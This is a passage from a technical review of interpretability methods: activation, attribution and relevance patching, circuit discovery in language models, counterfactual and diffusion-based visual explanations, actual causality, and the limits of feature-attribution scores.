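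Wang and colleagues used path patching on GPT-2 small to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head is a part of an attention layer with its own attention weights. The task was to supply the next word after a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". On average, the logit of the correct name was 3.56 higher than that of the other name. The corrupted sentences contained three unrelated names.

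Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found a few important heads in the last layers. Three of them, the name movers, contributed strongly to the correct answer. They then patched the paths leading into the name movers and found heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Working backwards in this way, they identified a circuit of 26 heads.

A map of the tokens could show that "Mary" and both occurrences of "John" matter, but not that some heads detect the repetition, others suppress the repeated name and others copy the name that is left. Patching by itself identifies only a component and the size of its effect, so the evidence that name movers copy names came from their attention weights and a separate test. In that test, the name a head attended to was among its five highest-scoring outputs in more than 95% of cases for name movers, compared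 with less than 20% for an average head. The circuit leaves out the MLP blocks, the small feed-forward networks between attention layers, even though the model could not do the task when Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP block after the first. It also describes only how the model handles sentences built from 15 templates, so it may not hold for other text.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every component, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let a and a′ be a component's activations on x and x′, and let g(a) be the output measure as a function of this activation, with the rest of the run on x unchanged. A Taylor expansion gives

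g(a′) − g(a) = (a′ − a) · ∇g(a) + terms of second and higher order.

The left side is the exact patching effect. Dropping the higher-order terms leaves the estimate (a′ − a) · ∇g(a), the activation difference multiplied by the gradient. When a′ = 0, the estimate is gradient times input with the sign reversed.

The estimate is good if the activation changes little or the rest of the network is nearly linear. It fails where the output is saturated. Suppose a hidden unit u holds the total brightness and the output is min(1, u). Patching u from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is 0. Patching u from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2.

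EAP-IG addresses this problem by using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over points on the line between the two inputs. In the example, the average slope is 0.5, which gives the correct −1. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that circuits from plain attribution patching reproduced the model's behaviour less well than those from EAP-IG. EAP-IG requires an additional forward and backward pass for each point.

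### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. If LRP gives an activation a the relevance a · ρ, the estimated patching effect is (a′ − a) · ρ. In *RelP* (2025), Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues used LRP-0 for linear layers. As in AttnLRP, they held the vector's size constant in normalisation layers and split relevance equally at gates. For smooth activation functions, they used the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.

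In a network with only linear layers and ReLUs, LRP-0 equals gradient times input, so these rules would make relevance patching identical to attribution patching. Any advantage must therefore come from other kinds of layer, such as normalisation. Suppose a layer divides a vector by its length, and the output measure is the first entry of the result minus the second. The measure is 1 for (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1), so replacing the first vector with the second has an effect of −2. At (1, 0), the slope of the measure is 0 for the first entry, because stretching the vector changes nothing, and −1 for the second. Attribution patching therefore estimates −1. Relevance patching holds the length at 1, which changes the slopes to 1 and −1 and gives the correct −2. It is exact here because both vectors have the same length, and activations from two prompts that differ in a name probably have similar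 lengths.

The ratio rule can make estimates better or worse. If min(1, u) is a single activation function, the ratio at u = 2 is 1/2. The rule then correctly estimates that patching u to 0 changes the output by −1. But it also estimates that patching u to 1 changes the output by −0.5. The output does not actually change in that case, and attribution patching correctly gives 0.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both approximations on 100 pairs of prompts of the "Mary and John" kind, in which the two names swapped roles. They correlated each method's scores with the exact patching effects. The residual stream is the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

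| Model | Residual stream: attribution / relevance patching | Attention outputs: attribution / relevance patching | MLP outputs: attribution / relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
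| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Its results were weakest for the largest model, Qwen2-7B, which is a concern for a method meant to save computation on large models. All the correlations come from one task, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimated effects are the right size.

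Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching with integrated gradients less directly. They used both methods to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, then mean-ablated everything outside each circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The circuits were about equally good, although integrated gradients needed ten steps. Relevance patching is therefore a computationally efficient way to find such circuits, but the comparison does not show which method estimates individual patching effects more accurately.

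### Consistency and specificity of circuits

A circuit for addition should contain mostly the same components from one sum to the next, and removing it should impair addition more than other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, the "Mary and John" task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components that scored highest under EAP-IG or relevance patching. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

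When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's own circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4% under relevance patching. But these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Under EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, and under relevance patching the difference was 5.4 points. When the components were individual MLP neurons, median coverage was about 4% under both methods, but the circuits were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 points under EAP-IG and 26.8 points under relevance patching.

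This is partly because many tasks use the same MLP blocks. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani acknowledge that this reuse may be how models generalise rather than a defect of circuit discovery. Even so, disabling a circuit of heads and blocks to remove one ability is likely to damage others.

The two methods also differed in which components they identified as important. The rank correlation between their scores averaged 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either), less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Ablating the EAP-IG circuits reduced accuracy more than ablating random sets of the same size and composition, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. For relevance patching, the average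 difference was 11%.

That seems hard to reconcile with the high correlations that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that Li and Subramani used relevance patching to estimate the effect of inserting clean activations into corrupted runs, which indicates what is sufficient to restore an answer, but then tested what was necessary to maintain it. They also used an additional LRP rule for attention. The choice between zero and mean ablation does not explain the result, because their main findings held with both.

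Some inconsistency may come from the model itself. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measured the effect of ablating each connection in Gemma-2-2B on addition problems with different numbers of digits. The important connections differed depending on whether the longer number came first, and swapping the lengths changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases. A model that relied on addition being commutative should show neither difference.

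### Path interventions in vision networks

In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024) intervene on image classifiers by changing weights instead of activations. Working down from the output for one class, they remove a unit's connections to the important units in the layer above and record how the class score changes over many images. The unit counts as critical if a statistical test at the 5% level finds a drop in the score, and as harmful if it finds a rise. This produces a graph of units and connections for the class. To make a map for one image, they combine the responses of the critical units, usually those in the last convolutional layer.

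They compared these maps with maps from integrated gradients, gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and other methods. Theirs changed least when they added noise to the images, partly because their method keeps the same set of critical units for a class, while the others start afresh with each image. They also replaced the highest-scoring regions of the image and measured how much the class probability fell. On this test, their maps did better than most alternatives on handwritten digits and small photographs, and about as well as the best one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, all the methods performed similarly.

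Unlike the maps, the graphs identify a class's critical units, which can then be masked. Masking fewer than 20% of these units sharply reduced accuracy on that class in four ImageNet networks, and masking half of them removed at most 3.8% of all neurons. A loss of accuracy is unsurprising because the units were selected using a drop in the class score, but the test used images that were not used in the selection.

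### Objections to patching

Researchers who choose different corrupted prompts can reach different conclusions about the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda accept that a patching result applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts. They recommend using small variations to explore a model, and a wide range that varies every part of the hypothesis to confirm that hypothesis. Limiting conclusions in this way is reasonable if researchers state which prompts they used, but it does not remove every arbitrary choice. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), earlier work found that circuit scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of the ablation.

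Backup components can hide the effect of ablating a component. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that normally do not copy the name began to copy it. The measured effect was therefore smaller than the name movers' normal contribution, just as removing one of two white pixels leaves min(1, x₁ + x₂) unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the compensation is usually incomplete. They cite a study in which backups made up about 70% of the lost contribution, leaving about 30% visible. Denoising can also reveal components that are each sufficient on their own.

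Another objection is that patching creates unnatural activations. In network B, patching the first hidden unit with its value for the black image leaves the two units at 0 and 1. Each value occurs on some image, but the combination never does, and no real input produces the resulting output of −1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such unnatural activations are common across many kinds of intervention. They matter because a patch may activate a pathway the network does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers have shown this can happen when patching selected directions in an activation, but that others dispute how common it is in practice.

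Patching between similar prompts reduces the problem because it tends to disturb the model less than ablation does. Software can also check for the problem. *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far a patched activation lies from the average activation, relative to the normal variation, and flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. Neither threshold is conclusive, because in hundreds of dimensions even ordinary activations lie much further than 2 from the average unless the distance is rescaled, and a large effect may be genuine.

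Finally, several circuits can pass the same test. In a simple example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only A, only B or both reproduces the output perfectly, and choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many perfect circuits in small trained networks and several valid interpretations of individual circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that the problem persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

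Stricter tests can narrow the choice of circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* argues that a circuit should be relatively unique if it both reproduces the behaviour and contains everything the model uses for it. In the two-unit example, intervening on one unit at a time is enough to identify the circuit. With an input of 0, setting either unit to 1 changes the full model's output to 1, and only the circuit with both units reproduces this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that circuits in large models are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. Researchers can also claim less, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that in many circuit studies they aim to show only that a set of components is sufficient, not that it is the smallest such set.

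## Counterfactuals: what change would alter the decision

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have produced a different output, such as the higher income that would have secured a loan. Finding one reverses the order of the interventions described so far, in which we make a change and then measure its effect on the output.

### The nearest input with a different answer

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation by its form. It states that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another if those variables had had other values and the rest had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. For an input x, a model f and a desired output y′, they look for the x′ that solves

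min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large when the output misses the target, and d measures the distance from the original input. In practice, the search minimises the sum for a fixed λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

The two-pixel function min(1, x₁ + x₂) has an output of 1 at (1, 1). Darkening only one pixel leaves the output at 1, so any counterfactual with an output below 0.5 must change both. Suppose the search minimizes λ times the squared gap between the output and a target of 0.5, plus d, the sum of the squared pixel changes. With λ = 1, the solution is the original image. With λ = 10, it is about (0.286, 0.286), with an output of 0.57, and with λ = 100 it is about (0.254, 0.254), with an output of 0.51. As λ grows, the solution approaches (0.25, 0.25), the nearest image with an output of 0.5. Slightly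 darker images have outputs below 0.5.

This answer shows how far to darken the pixels, which their leave-one-out effects of 0 and Shapley values of 0.5 do not, but it doesn't divide the output between the pixels. Testing a candidate image is still an intervention on the input, but the explanation includes only an image that changes the decision. Networks A and B have the same counterfactuals because the definition depends only on their outputs. A gradient-based search could get stuck at (1, 1), where the function is flat. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points, which can also lead to different solutions.

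The nearest point depends on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's absolute change by that feature's typical variation in the data and adding up the results, because the nearest point then tends to differ from the original in only a few features. If both pixels vary equally, all images from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5) with a total brightness of 0.5 are equally near by this measure. If the first pixel varies twice as much as the second, the nearest is (0, 0.5).

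They also tried the method on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would bring each predicted grade to the average. With plain squared distance, the search gave race meaningless values such as 0.3. When they allowed only the two values in the data, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

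### The same formula finds adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network make a mistake, such as a handwritten 0 with a few dots around it that a network reads as a 5. Programs find such inputs by minimising the same kind of sum, and Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name".

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees and defines the two differently:

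- A counterfactual to x is the nearest input that receives a different answer.
- An adversarial example to x is any input within a chosen distance ε that receives a different answer, where that answer is wrong.

A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that resembles a given 3, but no adversarial examples. An input can be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. Suppose a classifier calls an image "lit" if the two-pixel function gives at least 0.5. It would classify an image just darker than (0.25, 0.25) as not lit. That is an error if people would still call the image lit, which we can't determine from the network.

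A counterfactual should be close to the original input because unnecessary changes mislead. If a higher income would have been enough for the loan, but the explanation changes both income and gender, the applicant will wrongly conclude that gender played a part. An attacker does not need to explain the decision, and may even prefer an image further from the original that also fools other networks.

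For photographs, the smallest change that alters the network's answer usually produces an adversarial example. Freiesleben explains that training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images and that the classes lie far apart in it. A small change that alters the answer therefore probably leads to a region where the network has seen no examples and its answers are unreliable. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. The altered photograph still accurately shows how the network behaves, but a person who can't see the alteration learns little from it. Counterfactual methods for images therefore restrict which changes the search can make.

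### Swapping parts of two photographs

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take the changes from a second photograph that the network already assigns to the target class. A convolutional layer represents each photograph as a grid of cells, and the method replaces cells of the first grid with cells of the second:

F(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ F(I) + a ∘ P F(I′).

F(I) and F(I′) are the two grids, a is 1 for every cell to be replaced and 0 elsewhere, and P rearranges the cells of the second grid, so any of them can go in any position. The goal is to change the answer with as few replacements as possible. There are too many combinations to test, so the search tries each possible swap on its own, keeps the one that most raises the probability of the target class, and repeats until the answer changes. With a 16-by-16 grid, the first step alone has 65,536 possible swaps.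 To change the classification of a crested auklet to red-faced cormorant, the method picked out the beaks of the two birds.

This is activation patching combined with a search for a small patch, and it has the same drawback that the combined activations may not match those of any real image. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) likewise warns that swapping features between real images can leave artefacts. The original search could also replace an eye with a wing, so *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) requires both regions to show the same part of the object. It reports explanations 27% more semantically consistent than a competing method's.

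### Editing with a generative model

A generative model can produce changes that don't appear in any second photograph. One approach is to compress the image into a short code, called its latent representation, adjust the code until the classifier's answer changes, and decode it. The decoder has learned to generate realistic images, so the result is less likely to be noise.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first method to use this process for counterfactuals, by steering the noise removal with the classifier's gradients for the target class. Some later methods restrict where the edit can occur. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) introduces RCSB, which changes only a region chosen in advance, while *MaskDiME* (2026) adapts the region as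 it generates the image. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) presents ECED, which saves computation by editing the latent code instead of the pixels.

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also edits the code, but it addresses a conflict between the generator and the classifier. At each step, the generator moves the code in a direction v, towards a natural image, while the classifier pushes it in a direction u, towards the target class. If the two directions conflict, *CLEAR* weakens only the part of u that points against v. For v = (1, 0) and u = (−0.2, 1), its default setting changes u to about (−0.12, 1). In a test on smiles, removing the opposing part entirely lowered the share of changed decisions from 99.6% to 95.6%. Leaving u unchanged raised the average number of changed facial attributes from 1.30 to 2.16.

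Researchers usually measure validity by the flip rate, the share of edited images that receive the target answer. They measure closeness for faces by counting changed attributes, such as hair colour, and for other photographs by a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Realism scores compare statistics of the edited images with those of real ones. One such score, sFID, compares edited images with originals other than their own, so a method can't do well merely by changing little. Lower sFID values are better. The table shows Zeng and colleagues' results for adding or removing a smile and for turning horses into zebras or the reverse.

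| Method | Smile: flip rate | Smile: attributes changed | Smile: sFID | Horse/zebra: flip rate | Horse/zebra: similarity | Horse/zebra: sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 2.63 | 27.7 | 0.0% | 0.19 | 243.2 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 1.22 | 20.0 | 94.7% | 0.88 | 16.2 |
| ECED | not reported | 1.32 | 24.9 | 98.0% | 0.95 | 45.2 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 1.41 | 18.1 | 99.7% | 0.94 | 39.7 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 1.30 | 17.4 | 99.9% | 0.96 | 31.3 |

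DiME works on smiles but never changed the classifier's answer for a horse or zebra. The newer methods changed the classifier's decision at similar rates, though RCSB, which made the most realistic horses and zebras, changed the fewest. CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME.

An adversarial example with invisible changes could also do well on all three kinds of score. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) therefore adds a non-adversarial rate, which tests whether an edit merely exploits one model's weights. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) compares the explained network's prediction with that of a second network of the same design. These checks catch meaningless noise, but they also penalise an edit that correctly exposes a quirk found only in the explained network, which may be the most important finding for someone deciding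 whether to use that network.

### Actual causes and sufficient pixels

Work on actual causality asks which features caused the outcome in the case at hand. Under the but-for test, familiar from law, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. By this test, neither pixel of min(1, x₁ + x₂) caused the output at (1, 1), since the output stays at 1 without either one. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses the same structure in a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. His definition, which revises two earlier ones that he developed with Judea Pearl, calls a set of variables with their actual values a cause of an outcome if:

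1. The variables have these values, and the outcome occurs.
2. Some other values for them would prevent the outcome, possibly with certain other variables frozen at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

If the outcome is an output of at least 0.5, darkening both pixels prevents it but darkening only one does not, so the pair is the cause and each pixel is only part of a cause. The earlier definitions also allowed other variables to take values they did not actually have. If the second pixel were black, the first would decide the outcome, and vice versa, so each pixel is a cause under these definitions. For min(x₁, x₂), each pixel is a cause under all three definitions. Halpern considers it an advantage for a definition to distinguish the two cases.

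*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies the modified definition to pixels that do not affect one another. A cause is a minimal set of pixels whose change would alter the answer, so the pixels that change in the sparsest counterfactual form a cause. An explanation must also be sufficient: fixing its pixels guarantees the answer whatever values the other pixels take. In the two-pixel example, each white pixel is an explanation by itself but not a cause by itself. For min(x₁, x₂), each pixel is a cause, but only the two together are sufficient.

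Few sets of pixels in a real photograph guarantee an answer for every possible image, so Chockler and Halpern also define partial explanations, which need to hold only with a given probability. A photograph can have several explanations. In their example, a cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) looks for several such sets, while a method that returns only one would miss the others.

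The answer "no tumour" is harder to explain. Current tools usually start by ranking the pixels, but a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so no pixel obviously ranks highest. Chockler and Halpern propose using knowledge of the smallest possible tumour. A net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that tumour would rule out a tumour anywhere. A counterfactual image would show a tumour in only one place, which explains little about why the network found none elsewhere.

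Which pixels count as causes also depends on which variables the analysis includes. If network B's hidden units are included, the second can be frozen at its actual value of 1 while the first pixel is set to 0. The first hidden unit then falls from 2 to 1 and the output falls to 1 − 1 = 0, so the first pixel is now a cause by itself. In network A, neither pixel becomes a cause by itself, because darkening only one leaves the output at 1 whether or not the hidden unit is frozen. Halpern gets a similar change in the forest fire example by adding variables for how the fire started. He argues that anyone who includes such variables cares about the mechanism. But no image sets both of B's hidden units to 1, so this result has the same weakness as patching.

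### Which counterfactual to show

One input can have many counterfactuals. At (1, 1), darkening either pixel to just under 0.5 brings min(x₁, x₂) below 0.5, and the two resulting images are equally close to the original. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals and selecting them by relevance, for example by whether the person can change the variable. This works well for someone who wants advice, but it is less satisfactory for an audit, because whoever selects the counterfactuals can leave out the revealing one. A lender could report that a higher income would have secured the loan and omit that a different race would have done so too.

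### What the generator adds

A realistic edit may reflect what the generator has learned about zebras rather than the features the classifier uses. The generator may change the mane and the grass as well as the stripes, even if the classifier responds only to stripes. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, illustrate this with a classifier for blond hair. In its training data, blond hair was correlated with the label "female", and some methods change both hair colour and apparent gender. If the classifier's output changes after such an edit, this shows that the whole edit was sufficient to change it, but not that every part was necessary.

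Restricting the edit to a region helps if the region contains only the feature in question. CLEAR copies the original pixels everywhere outside its region, but it chooses the region from a Grad-CAM map, so an error in the map can put the edit in the wrong place. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the outside pixels unchanged doesn't show that the region was chosen correctly.

Bender and colleagues instead edit one component at a time. A pretrained network encodes the image as a vector z, and a dictionary contains directions v that ideally each represent one visual feature. The method computes z′ = z + δv, where δ is the size of the change. A diffusion model turns z′ into an image, and the researchers check whether the classifier's prediction changes. These edits showed that a classifier for distinguishing freight cars from passenger cars relied on railway tracks. Correcting this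 raised average accuracy across the combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, which suggests that the shortcut was real. However, the method can't find a cue that has no direction in the dictionary. The directions' labels also need checking, since the edited images showed that "tracks" meant a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general.

### Changes that fail outside the model

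Freiesleben describes an applicant who could get a loan by reporting two more pets than she has. The counterfactual is true of the model but useless as honest advice. Wachter and colleagues' definition also holds all other variables constant, though an applicant may have to change careers to earn more. They suggest changing such variables together, but say that their approach does not rely on knowing the causal structure of the world. This is defensible for explaining a past decision, but advice about what to do next requires knowing that structure.

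A valid counterfactual for a photograph can also fail when theScene is changed instead of the image file. In the earlier glare example, brightening the pixel in the file lowers the output, but turning up the lamp also brightens the neighbouring pixel and leaves the output unchanged.

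## When contribution scores predict the effect of interventions

Testing every pixel by intervention takes at least one run of the network per pixel, and testing combinations takes many more. Most attribution methods need far fewer runs, so they could replace these tests if their scores predicted the results. The scores do predict them exactly in linear models, but in other networks a score may predict the effect of one intervention on a pixel and fail to predict the effect of another.

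### Linear models and linear regions

Take a linear model f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b and a black baseline, so that a removed pixel has the value 0. Four methods then give pixel i the same score, wᵢxᵢ:

- LRP-0 passes down the fraction wᵢxᵢ/f of the output f, which is wᵢxᵢ.
- Integrated gradients multiplies the pixel's change, xᵢ, by the average slope, which is wᵢ because the slope never varies.
- The Shapley value averages the effect of adding the pixel to different sets of other pixels, and that effect is always wᵢxᵢ.
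- Leave-one-out sets the pixel to 0, which lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ.

For the three-pixel classifier from the first section, all four give (6, −2, 0). The scores also predict the effect of removing several pixels together, because the separate effects add up. With a different baseline x′, the last three methods give wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), but LRP-0 still gives wᵢxᵢ.

A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Within such a region, f(x) = Σᵢ gᵢxᵢ + c, where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i and c is a constant. If the image stays in the region as pixel i darkens to 0, the output falls by exactly gᵢxᵢ, which is both gradient times input and the LRP-0 score. Because these regions are convex, comparing the units' on/off states before and after the edit is enough to check this condition. But the check requires running the network on the edited image, which gives the new output directly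 and makes the prediction unnecessary.

Integrated gradients equals gradient times input if the black image lies in the same region as the input. Shapley values also equal it if every partly blackened image lies there too. When the input to network A is (0.25, 0.5), the hidden unit stays active for all of these images, so every method in the list gives the contribution scores (0.25, 0.5).

These conditions are hard to meet in a deep network because, as Sixt and Landgraf point out, the linear regions may be tiny. Even a single ReLU switching off can cause a large error. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12, gradient times input gives x a score of 12, but setting x to 0 lowers the output by only 2.

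### Redundant pixels

At (1, 1), either pixel alone is enough to keep the output of min(1, x₁ + x₂) at 1. Each method gives the two pixels equal scores for this input, so the table lists one score per network.

| Method | Score per pixel, network A | Score per pixel, network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input and LRP-0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 1 |
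| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| z⁺ rule | 0 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RISE, keeping each pixel half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Average causal effect, other pixel uniform | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |

In this example, blackening either of the two pixels alone has no effect, but blackening both lowers the output by 1. Scores of 0 predict only the first result, and scores of 0.5 predict only the second. No method can assign scores that predict both results by addition, because each score would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be 1. An image with n pixels has 2ⁿ − 1 sets of pixels that someone could remove, but a map has only n scores to predict the effects of removing them.

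*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it proves a positive result for methods that score groups. In the example, a joint score of 1 for the pair would correctly predict the effect of removing both.

LRP-0 matches leave-one-out in the table only because the function's output stays constant as one pixel darkens from 1 to 0. At the input (1, 0.5), gradient times input is still 0 for both pixels, but blackening the first lowers the output to 0.5.

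### Joint dependence, absent pixels and conflicts

Three more cases show different ways in which the scores can part from the effects. All baselines in this table are black.

| Method | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (1, 0) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input and LRP-0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
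| Shapley value | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Leave-one-out | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

Blackening either pixel removes the whole output of min(x₁, x₂), but the slope-based methods give the brighter pixel a score of 0. Shapley values are positive for both pixels, but they cannot distinguish an output that needs both pixels from one that needs only one of them. At (1, 1), both min(x₁, x₂) and min(1, x₁ + x₂) have an output of 1 and Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5). Blackening one pixel reduces min(x₁, x₂) to 0 but leaves min(1, x₁ + x₂) at 1.

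In the middle column, the second pixel is black, and raising it to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Every method except the plain gradient gives this pixel a score of 0, which correctly predicts the effect of removing it, since blackening a black pixel does nothing. The gradient of −1 exactly predicts the effect of brightening the pixel, but gradient times input loses this information by multiplying by 0. With a white baseline, integrated gradients, Shapley values and leave-one-out would all give (0, 1) instead. So a map for an image of a horse, made with a black baseline, may not show that white stripes would have changed the answer to "zebra".

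In the last column, the second pixel is bright enough to reduce the output to 0. Leave-one-out gives it a score of −1, because removing it would raise the output to 1, but the gradient-based scores are zero for both pixels. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues that gradient-based methods generally fail to capture such conflicts between features accurately.

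### The impossibility theorem

These examples leave open whether a user could still learn something about interventions from the scores by a less direct reading. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for an important class of methods and questions this is impossible without further assumptions. They consider a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved a limited distance from its present value. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and must choose between them by looking only at the scores. The theorem has four premises:

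1. The method is complete, either for one baseline or for an average over several.
2. The method is linear in the following sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the score that its own function would receive alone.
3. At least some of the baseline lies outside the range that the user asks about. If the question concerns brightness from 0.9 to 1.1, a black baseline qualifies.
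4. The class of possible models is rich. It contains models that behave as either hypothesis describes inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition when the hypotheses themselves are piecewise linear.

The user is correct if they accept the first hypothesis when it is true or reject it when the second is true. The worst-case probabilities of these two correct decisions, each taken over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis, add up to at most 1. The user could reach 1 by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

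The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. Suppose a pixel has brightness 1 and the baseline is 0. The first model's output is 1 at brightness 0, falls to 0.9 at brightness 0.9, and then rises with a slope of 1. The second model's output is also 1 at brightness 0, but it rises to 1.1 at brightness 0.9 and then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 1 at the baseline and at the input, so completeness requires a score of 0 for both. A user who answers "rising" with probability p on seeing a 0 is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. The same construction works with more pixels because linearity keeps this pixel's score separate from the rest.

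Conversely, two models can behave identically near the image and receive any two different scores, because they differ near the baseline. A small score therefore does not by itself show that a feature has no effect, though it is often read that way. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

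### What the theorem covers and what escapes it

Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values are both complete and linear, so the theorem covers them. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but do not prove one. When a model's input is a single pixel, completeness alone determines the pixel's score, so DeepLIFT's rescale rule also gives the pixel a score of 0 in both example models.

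The theorem doesn't cover LRP, because it assumes that scores depend only on the function, and most LRP rules also depend on how the network computes it. LRP-0 depends only on the function in a ReLU network, but it isn't complete. In the example, it gives scores of 1 and −1, which have the right signs for a small change. Blackening the pixel would leave both outputs at 1, so the complete methods' score of 0 correctly predicts the effect of that intervention, unlike LRP-0's scores.

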